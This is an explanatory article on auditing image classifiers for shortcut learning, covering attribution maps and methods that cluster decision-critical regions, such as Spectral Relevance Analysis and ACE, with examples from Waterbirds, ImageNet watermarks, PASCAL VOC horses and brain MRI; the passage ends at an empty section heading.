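# Auditing image classifiers by clustering the regions that drive their decisions

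## What does a map of important image regions tell a reviewer, and what does it leave out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "carton". Developers train it on labelled photographs and then measure its accuracy, the share of new photographs that it labels correctly. A classifier that labels a mallard "waterbird" because of the lake behind it scores as well on that photograph as one that responds to the bill and webbed feet. Accuracy does not reveal the difference unless the test photographs include mallards away from water, such as on a lawn.

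One way to find faults in an image classifier is to first compute which parts of each photograph raised the score of the predicted class. An algorithm then clusters those parts, or the maps that show them, and a person, the *reviewer*, judges each cluster instead of each photograph. The reviewer looks for *concepts*, which are recognisable visual properties that recur across images, such as "beak" or "watermark", and decides which should influence the label.

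### From photograph to class score

The classic image classifier is a convolutional neural network. It slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, layer after layer. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Later ones respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still record roughly where those parts are.

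The last stage turns feature maps into class scores. In the simplest design the network averages each feature map over its positions, multiplies the average by a learned weight, and adds up the products. With feature maps $A^k$ of $Z$ positions each, the score of class $c$ is

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

and a final function, the softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Vision transformers, the other common family, cut the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, but they too end in internal features from which a last layer computes the class scores.

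The formula does not distinguish between a filter that responds to webbed feet and one that responds to ripples. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training photographs. If ripples appear in nineteen of every twenty waterbird photographs, a large weight on ripples reduces those errors very well.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A *core feature* is part of what the label means, as webbed feet are part of what "waterbird" means. A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning. A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

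In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation between bird class and background. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The smallest of the four combinations of class and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

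A classifier that ignores the bird and answers from the background alone is right on 95% of photographs with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. But its accuracy is 0% on waterbirds over land and on landbirds over water. This is why Sagawa and colleagues report both the average accuracy and the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

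They measured both figures for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, after ordinary training with no precautions against shortcuts. They did the same on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
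| Background-only rule, Waterbirds | 95% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds, one pass through the training data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA, one pass through the training data | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% |

After one pass through the training data, the Waterbirds network is hard to distinguish from a rule that uses only the background. Full training raises its average accuracy by 3.5 points and its worst-group accuracy by 53. On CelebA, the averages differ by 0.2 points and the worst-group accuracies by 16. The average changes so little because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that set.

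Worst-group accuracy, however, requires *group labels*, which record each image's class and whether a known spurious feature is present. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, point out that such labels rarely exist in practice, and anyone able to write them must already suspect that the classifier relies on the spurious feature.

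ImageNet, a widely used collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, has no group labels, and one of its shortcuts arose by accident. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that many training photographs of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, has such a watermark. ResNet-50 labels 48% of these validation photographs correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

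Li and colleagues then laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The new watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" instead of naming a factory, so the presence of such writing was evidently enough to change the model's predictions, whatever it said.

The problem affects other classes besides "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, inserted random seven-character strings into 998 ImageNet photographs and tested how well each class score in 20 pretrained networks separated the marked copies from the clean ones. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded to Chinese characters, and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores did. With Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, the most responsive classes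 were ones such as "web site" and "book jacket", which normally include writing.

Writing is a core feature of a book jacket but a spurious feature of a broom, and no statistic of the training photographs distinguishes the two cases. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) states that shortcuts cannot be identified without side information, citing a proof that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. Someone who knows what a broom is therefore has to judge whether the writing is spurious.

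### How an attribution map traces a score back to the image

An *attribution map* is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each location contributed to a given prediction. A *decision-critical region* is a part of the image where those scores are high. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for computing these maps.

Grad-CAM starts from the score $y^c$ of one chosen class, before the softmax. It computes the gradient of that score with respect to every entry of the last convolutional feature maps, which is to say how fast the score would change if that entry grew slightly. Averaging the gradients over all positions of feature map $k$ gives one weight for the whole feature map:

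$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those locations probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

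Suppose one feature map responds to ripples and has weight 0.8 for "waterbird", while another responds to bills and has weight 0.2. In a cell over the lake, the ripple map has a value of 5 and the bill map 0, so the cell's score is 0.8 × 5 = 4. In a cell over the bill, the values are reversed and the score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The attribution map will be bright over the lake, which gives a reviewer reason to suspect a shortcut.

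In the simple network described above, the weights $\alpha_k^c$ equal the learned weights $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. Before the ReLU, the map therefore divides the class score among the locations it came from. Using gradients extends the same idea to networks with a more complicated last stage.

The map is coarse. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths its edges, but adds no detail. The thin strokes of a watermark and the cardboard beneath them can easily fall in the same cell.

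Other methods produce finer maps or start from different principles. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its whole share of the score among the neurons that fed it, until the full score is distributed over the pixels. Shapley-value methods, taken from game theory, estimate each image part's average effect on the score over many combinations of the other parts.

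### Why single maps do not make an audit

A map of important regions shows only where the evidence lay, even when it is faithful to the network's computation, and not every map is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The high scores fall on its head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered, or how much the head counted relative to the plumage. When Achtibat and colleagues separated the contributions of the network's internal channels, they found that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's body, which few people would have guessed from a bright patch on the head.

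Their portraits show this more clearly. The maps for three faces given to an age-estimating network all had high scores around the eyes, but the relevant properties differed. They were large irises and round eyes for the face the network placed between 3 and 7 years, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the one between 25 and 32, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the one over 60.

In carton photographs, a map can also leave it unclear which feature the classifier used. The watermarks are generally at the centre, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), and there is often a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner. High scores in the corner are immediately suspicious, but high scores at the centre could come from either the watermark or the box, since people tend to put the thing they photograph in the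 middle.

A single map also doesn't show how common a fault is. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttributionScanner* that a reviewer who finds one odd map cannot tell whether the fault is rare or common without going through all the others, which is hardly feasible. Random sampling is of limited help, since a reviewer of the Waterbirds training set would see a waterbird on land only about once in 86 images. Anders and colleagues add that combining thousands of single maps into a view of the model is laborious and depends on the examiner's keen perception and knowledge of the field, so people tend to find the faults they already had in mind.

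Averaging all the maps into one is quick, but it obscures patterns that occur in only some of the images. If only some of the carton photographs have a timestamp in the corner, the average shows a faint smudge there, which a reviewer will probably overlook. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) examined five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that several distinct spatial patterns with different error rates can coexist in one dataset, and that a single dataset-wide map does not represent them.

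### Three things to cluster

Clustering is a middle course between examining a single map and averaging all of them. The usual algorithm, k-means, takes items described by lists of numbers and a number of clusters, *k*, that the user chooses. It places *k* provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing, leaving the clusters unnamed.

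Researchers have no agreed way to choose *k*. Kuhn and colleagues use two clusters of images, report that more brought no benefit, and then look at the 20 images nearest each centre. Xuan and colleagues keep raising *k* until the items in each cluster have an average cosine similarity to their centre of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. K-means can only group items by what the numbers describe, and studies in this area that all use the term "clustering" do quite different things.

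Some algorithms cluster the pixels within one image, joining neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, often called superpixels, that roughly follow the outlines of objects. Achtibat and colleagues add up relevance over such patches to find which concept dominates each part of a bird. Clustering pixels this way gives no information about any other image, so it can only be a preparatory step for an audit.

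Clustering regions means collecting the decision-critical regions from many images and grouping them by their internal features. Bills should then be grouped with bills and ripples with ripples, wherever they appear in the image. Xuan and colleagues use a similar method. They keep one list of numbers per image, but they average the network's features over the image with the attribution scores as weights, so high-scoring regions dominate the list.

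Clustering whole maps across a dataset compares the maps without the photographs. Each map is a grid of scores for one image, and two maps are similar when their high scores lie in the same places. Maps that highlight timestamps in the bottom right corner would fall into one cluster, but a map that highlights a bill at the left edge would probably be separated from one that highlights a bill at the right. Achara and colleagues apply k-means to such grids, which they derive from the attribution maps of three models. An earlier method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, also works on whole maps, and researchers used it to find the carton watermark shortcut in VGG-16.

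## What does clustering whole attribution maps reveal?

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to survey a classifier's decision rules over an entire dataset. To their knowledge, no earlier method did this even semi-automatically. SpRAy usually clusters the attribution maps of all test images of one class, and a reviewer then checks what the images in each cluster have in common.

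### Spectral Relevance Analysis step by step

The first step is to compute an attribution map for every image, which Lapuschkin and colleagues did with layer-wise relevance propagation. The second is to shrink the maps to one size so that photographs of different shapes can be compared. They summed the scores within blocks of pixels to reduce each map to a 20 by 20 grid, or 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

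The third step turns the maps into a graph, with one node per map. Each map is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the maps whose grids differ least from its own, cell by cell. For $n$ maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k = \log n$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if map $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of map $i$ and 0 otherwise. Since $j$ can be a neighbour of $i$ when $i$ is not a neighbour of $j$, they keep the larger of $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$, which makes every link mutual.

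The fourth step computes the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the weights $W$ and the number of links $d_i$ at each node:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}(d_1, \dots, d_n), \qquad L = D - W$$

To see why this matrix is useful, attach a number $x_i$ to each map. Then

$$x^\top L\, x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

which is zero only if linked maps always carry the same number. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers that $L$ merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An eigenvalue of zero therefore belongs to a list that is constant within each connected piece of the graph, and there are exactly as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate pieces.

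Real maps rarely fall into completely separate pieces, so the fifth step is to sort the eigenvalues and look for a few close to zero followed by a sudden jump, the *eigengap*. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the suggested number of clusters. K-means then groups the maps by their entries in the eigenvectors, and the reviewer inspects the result. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, $L_{\mathrm{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

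Suppose six maps each have four cells. In maps 1 to 4, the high scores fall on a horse in the upper half of the photograph. In maps 5 and 6, they fall on a logo in the bottom left corner.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

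With $k = 1$, each map links to its single nearest neighbour. Maps 5 and 6 are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ apart, while the nearest horse map to map 5 is map 4, at a distance of $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$. The two logo maps therefore link to each other. Maps 2, 3 and 4 all have map 1 as their nearest neighbour, so map 1 has three links and every other map has one:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

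The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The two zeros mean there are two clusters, and their eigenvectors can be written as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which show the cluster each map belongs to. If a stray link joined maps 4 and 5, the second eigenvalue would rise from 0 to about 0.32 while the third stayed at 1. The gap between these two eigenvalues would still suggest two clusters, but less clearly.

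### The horse photographs of PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They compared a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, a design from before deep learning that passes a statistical summary of small edge patterns to a linear classifier. Average precision measures, from 0 to 100, how well a classifier ranks photographs with the object above those without it. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 and the network 81.6, so average precision gave no reason to distrust either.

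The maps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four clusters. In one, the high scores lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two both showed a source tag, a line of text naming the website the photograph came from. One of these clusters contained portrait-format photographs and the other landscape-format ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left. For the network's maps and for the photographs, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single cluster. Clustering the photographs without the maps would not have revealed the tag.

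Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output for the horse.

The method's best-known result, on the horse class, concerns a fault that the researchers had already found by reading single maps. The aeroplane class is therefore better evidence that clustering can reveal something new. The network needed square inputs, so the software filled the missing strips of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this often added plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy separated a small cluster of maps with high scores on those bands, a pattern that a manual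 inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then filled the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most. On photographs without aeroplanes, strips of plain sky blue raised the score. Most of the network's evidence still came from the aeroplane itself, but a camera pointed at an empty sky could plausibly set off false alarms.

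The eigenvalues also help decide which class to inspect first. A small second eigenvalue means that the maps nearly separate into two groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes this way, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier but sixth for the network, where "aeroplane" came third. Anders and colleagues later scaled the method up to ImageNet.

### Brain scans with the skull removed

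Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to medical imaging. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examines what networks use to distinguish the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. Software often prepares such scans by skull-stripping, which erases everything outside the brain and leaves a sharp artificial edge against a black background.

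They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from a public research database, matched the groups by age and sex, and kept all scans of one person in the same part of the data. They prepared eight versions of each scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each set of four, one version kept the grey values and the others turned every point black or white, using a low, middle or high brightness threshold. Black-and-white scans keep shapes but lose the texture within the tissue. For each version, they trained a small three-dimensional convolutional network up to 30 times, with different splits of the data and different starting weights.

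The AUC in the table measures how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average correlation between a network's attribution maps and those of the network trained on stripped grey-value scans.

| Scan | Brightness threshold | AUC | Correlation with reference maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | none (grey values) | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Whole head | 13.75% | 0.63 | 0.08 |
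| Whole head | 27.5% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Whole head | 41.25% | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Stripped | none (grey values) | 0.82 | 1 (reference) |
| Stripped | 13.75% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Stripped | 27.5% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Stripped | 41.25% | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Stripping raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82, and removing all texture from the stripped scans lowered it little or not at all. High attribution scores were concentrated along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the brain's volume and outline, which stripping makes conspicuous, and hardly use the contrast between grey and white matter. They also applied spectral clustering to the maps as a supplementary analysis, but their main argument for the shortcut comes from comparing the eight versions.

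The case is weaker than the one against the source tag. A website's name has nothing to do with horses, but brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use the volume of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, as a marker. An outline that reflects shrinkage could therefore count as a core feature. Each version of the scans also had its own networks, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that they relied on the same evidence. The areas holding the strongest 40% of attribution overlapped with those of the reference network by only 24% to 31%. Whole-head scans at the highest threshold reached 0.78 without any stripping. Still, the study shows that a routine preparation step can change which regions a network relies on, which a reviewer would not learn from the accuracy of one finished model.

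### Comparing three models instead of one

With SpRAy, the reviewer decides whether a cluster reflects a shortcut. Achara and colleagues try to build part of that judgement into the maps before clustering them, which requires knowing the suspected spurious feature in advance. They call this feature the sensitive attribute, although in their experiments it can be a background or a hospital as well as a person's sex.

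Achara and colleagues train two models in addition to the one under audit. A reference model learns the same task from data in which the attribute is about equally common in both classes, so relying on the attribute helps it little. An attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. They then compute an attribution map for the same image from each of the three models, divide each map into a grid, average the scores within each cell and replace the averages with their ranks. This puts the three maps on one scale even if their raw scores differ in size.

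Let $u$ be the list of ranks for the audited model, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the reference model. A plain correlation between $u$ and $v$ would say little, because all three models may give high scores to the middle of the picture. Achara and colleagues therefore use a partial correlation. They predict $u$ from $w$ with a straight line and keep the errors of that prediction, written $r_{u|w}$, do the same for $v$, and correlate what remains:

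$$\rho_{\mathrm{sc}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}), \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{task}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|v},\, r_{w|v})$$

The shortcut alignment $\rho_{\mathrm{sc}}$ is high when the audited model and the attribute model rely on the same regions beyond what the reference model explains. The task alignment $\rho_{\mathrm{task}}$ measures what the audited model shares with the reference model beyond what the attribute model explains.

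Each correlation is a sum over grid cells, so it can be divided among them. With $R$ cells, and with $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ as the two standardised errors at cell $i$,

$$c_i = z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i}, \qquad \mathrm{corr} = \frac{1}{R-1} \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i$$

The positive values of $c_i$ form a shortcut contribution map and a task contribution map for each image. These maps are harder to read than ordinary attribution maps because a cell also gets a positive value if both models rank it *lower* than expected. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the values as a measure of importance or as proof of causation.

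Achara and colleagues join the two maps of each image into one list and cluster the lists in two ways. K-means puts each image into exactly one group. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates the table of all lists as a product of two matrices with no negative entries, $V \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a recurring spatial pattern, and each row of $W$ gives the amount of every pattern in one image. An image can therefore belong partly to a group with evidence along the lower edge and partly to one with evidence around the hair. They use eight groups in the main experiments because that number is convenient for inspection, and do not claim that the data contain eight shortcuts.

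They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on five datasets, after building strong spurious correlations into the training images. In their CelebA training set, for example, 4,500 of the 5,000 blond people are women and 4,500 of the 5,000 others are men. The test sets contain equal numbers of every combination. To check whether the groups could help a reviewer find errors, they split each test set in half, measured each group's error rate on one half, and used these rates to rank the images in the other half. The table gives the share of all errors that fall in the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk. A random 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors.

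| Dataset: label (attribute) | Network | K-means groups | NMF groups | NMF on the audited model's maps alone | Low task alignment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair (gender) | Transformer | 56.9% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 64.8% |
| | ResNet | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 63.5% |
| CheXpert: fluid around the lungs (sex) | Transformer | 45.3% | 57.1% | 32.6% | 60.8% |
| | ResNet | 34.8% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 43.0% |
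| Waterbirds: bird type | Transformer | 34.6% | 48.1% | 29.2% | 46.2% |
| | ResNet | 55.6% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 79.5% |
| Camelyon17: tumour (medical centre) | Transformer | 31.2% | 43.4% | 21.6% | 55.3% |
| | ResNet | 42.7% | 46.2% | 34.5% | 53.6% |
| ISIC2019: melanoma (image source) | Transformer | 28.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 44.2% |
| | ResNet | 30.9% | 31.5% | 26.1% | 34.5% |

NMF beats k-means in all ten settings, though the difference is negligible on the ISIC2019 skin photographs with ResNet. The last column shows that sorting the images by $\rho_{\mathrm{task}}$, without clustering, finds more errors than the groups do in nine of the ten settings. A variant of the groups that also uses the negative values of $c_i$ finds slightly more errors than sorting does in nine settings, but its maps are harder to interpret because they include places where the models disagree. Clustering therefore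 adds little to a single number per image for finding errors, but it shows the reviewer where the evidence lay and which images share the pattern.

In one CelebA group, the transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, which points the reviewer to blond men, who were rare in training. In every Waterbirds group, more than half of the strongest task cells fell on the bird, which covers 13.4% of the average picture, and over nine tenths of the strongest shortcut cells fell outside it. The selection of risky images is less stable. When Achara and colleagues repeated the training, two versions of a model shared between 26% and 53% of the images in their NMF-based selections, compared with 20% expected by chance.

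To test whether the marked places affect the predictions, they also covered 32 of the 256 grid cells in each image. Covering the strongest task cells for the image's group lowered the accuracy of the Waterbirds ResNet by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random cells, while covering the strongest shortcut cells raised it by 1.3. The task maps evidently mark something the model relies on. The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Covering what misleads the model should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute, but covering the cells marked by the group shortcut maps did so in only three of the ten settings. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the gap widened by 8 to 10 points. The medical centres there may differ in stain or scanner, which affect the whole image rather than a particular place that could be covered.

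A second intervention changed the network's internal features while leaving the image alone. Achara and colleagues multiplied the features at each location $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - s_i)(1 + t_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are shortcut and task contributions between 0 and 1, after subtracting what the two maps have in common. A pure shortcut location thus drops to zero and a pure task location doubles. With the group maps, the gap narrowed on average in all ten settings, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.7. Several of the smaller gains are well within the variation between training runs. Repeating the correction five times narrowed the transformer's gap on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, by 20.3 points from an initial 36.9, without any retraining. The same treatment of the ResNet on CheXpert widened its gap by 6.2 points, so it is not a dependable repair.

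Like worst-group accuracy, the full method depends on group labels for a feature that someone already suspects. It also requires two extra models. For Waterbirds, the balanced training set alone has 10,000 images, 2,500 of each combination. The 2019 method needs no such labels, so it could find blue bands that no one had thought to look for. The table's fifth column suggests how much performance drops without the attribute. Clustering only the audited model's maps comes within four points of the full method for the ResNet on CelebA and Waterbirds, but is barely better than chance for the transformer on Camelyon17. Achara and colleagues suggest first finding candidate attributes with other methods that search for groups of images with many errors, then testing the attributes one at a time.

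### When the evidence moves

Both SpRAy and the three-model method compare maps position by position, which limits the faults they can find. In the four-cell example, suppose one map has its whole score of 10 on a horse at the top left, another on a horse at the top right, and a third on a logo at the bottom left. Any two of these maps are $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ apart, so the two horse maps are as far from each other as either is from the logo map. A coarser grid tolerates small shifts, but it also merges separate things that lie close together.

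Clustering revealed the source tag because the tag stayed near the same edge. It still fell into two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, presumably because shrinking them all to a square grid moved and stretched the tag differently. The Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag may also have been unusually easy to detect. The classifier computes separate summaries for fixed parts of the picture, such as quarters and horizontal strips, and Lapuschkin and colleagues think this encourages it to rely on particular places.

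The network's maps had high scores wherever the horses were, and they formed one broad cloud with no clear divisions. This was harmless because the network was relying on the horse itself. But if it had relied on the saddle, the high scores would have moved in much the same way, and the problem would probably not have shown up in the eigenvalues. Reliance on the ripples behind a waterbird would be similarly hard to detect, because they can appear on any side of the bird.

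This is less of a problem for images that share a layout. Tinauer and colleagues warped every brain to a standard template, and the faces in CelebA and the chests in CheXpert are roughly aligned, so a given cell usually covers the same part of the body. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and ISIC2019 vary more in layout, but did not measure how much this affects their groups.

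Clustering whole maps can also group different concepts together. A timestamp and a photographer's logo in the same corner produce nearly identical maps, so they fall into one cluster even though they may need different remedies. A finer grid would not separate them, because the maps would still contain only positions and scores.

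## How are regions grouped by what they show?

An algorithm can also compare regions by their *activations*, the numbers that a layer's filters produce. Two bills in opposite corners of two photographs share few grid cells but trigger many of the same filters, so clustering by activations can group them. It can also separate a timestamp from a logo in the same corner if the network responds to them differently.

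### Automatic Concept-based Explanations

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presented such a method, ACE, which several later methods extend or use as a baseline. ACE examines one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 100 randomly chosen classes, using 50 training photographs from each.

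The first step divides every photograph into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse division is meant to capture whole objects, the middle one parts such as wheels, and the fine one textures and colours. Each photograph yields 145 overlapping segments, so a class of 50 photographs yields 7,250.

The second step passes each segment through the network by itself. ACE resizes the segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the area around it with grey. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) also processes segments alone, because activations computed on the full photograph could mix in information from outside the segment, such as the lake around a bird's bill. ACE records the activations of one late layer, a compromise between earlier layers, which are better for comparing textures and colours, and later ones,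 which are better for comparing objects.

In the third step, k-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, but k-means gave the best results. One of the others typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge.

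The fourth step discards clusters that are too rare or too small. A cluster stays if it meets any one of three conditions, shown here for 50 photographs:

| Photographs that contribute segments | Segments in the cluster |
|---|---|
| at least 26 | any number |
| at least 13 | more than 50 |
| any number | more than 100 |

The last two conditions make sense only if cluster size is counted before trimming, since trimming leaves at most 40 segments. The rules are meant to remove clusters such as the many similar segments from a patch of grass that fills much of one photograph. Asphalt passes because it appears in almost every photograph of a police van. The rules measure how common a feature is, not how much it influences the prediction, so a timestamp in five of the 50 photographs would almost never pass.

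### Scoring a cluster with a concept activation vector

ACE uses a concept activation vector to estimate whether a cluster matters to the class. This vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that points towards a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

To find it, one collects examples of the concept and a set of random images, computes the activations of both, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to it, with length 1, pointing to the side where the concept's examples lie. Let $f(x)$ be the activations for an image $x$ and $h$ the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a class score. The sensitivity of that score to the concept $C$ is

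$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

which is the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved a little towards the concept. The score for the whole class, called TCAV, is the share of its images $X$ for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations and $v_C = (0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with the gradient $(2, -1)$ has a sensitivity of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and one with the gradient $(1, -1)$ has a sensitivity of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. If 40 of 50 photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is $40/50 = 0.8$.

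Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score has two limits that matter to a reviewer. It reflects only whether the concept raises the class score in each photograph, so a slight increase in every photograph gives the same TCAV score of 1 as a large one. It also describes a hypothetical change, so the photographs need not contain the concept.

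Kim and colleagues relied on a person to choose each concept and supply examples. ACE uses the segments in each cluster as the examples, so a reviewer can find a watermark without first suspecting one. For police vans, ACE gave high importance to the word "Police" and low importance to the asphalt. For basketballs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training photographs of that class and found a jersey in 48. If the label refers to the ball, the jersey is a spurious feature.

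Two experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues support the scores. In the first, they removed the five most important concepts from photographs that the network had classified correctly, and it then misclassified more than 80% of them. This is a weak test for an audit, because the five concepts may well include most of the object. In the second, more informative experiment, they made 100 collages per class by pasting segments from the class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. Pieces of jersey were apparently enough for the network to predict "basketball". For 20 of the 100 classes, it assigned more than 80% of the collages to the right class, although no object was intact.

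### Clusters that look alike and clusters that people can name

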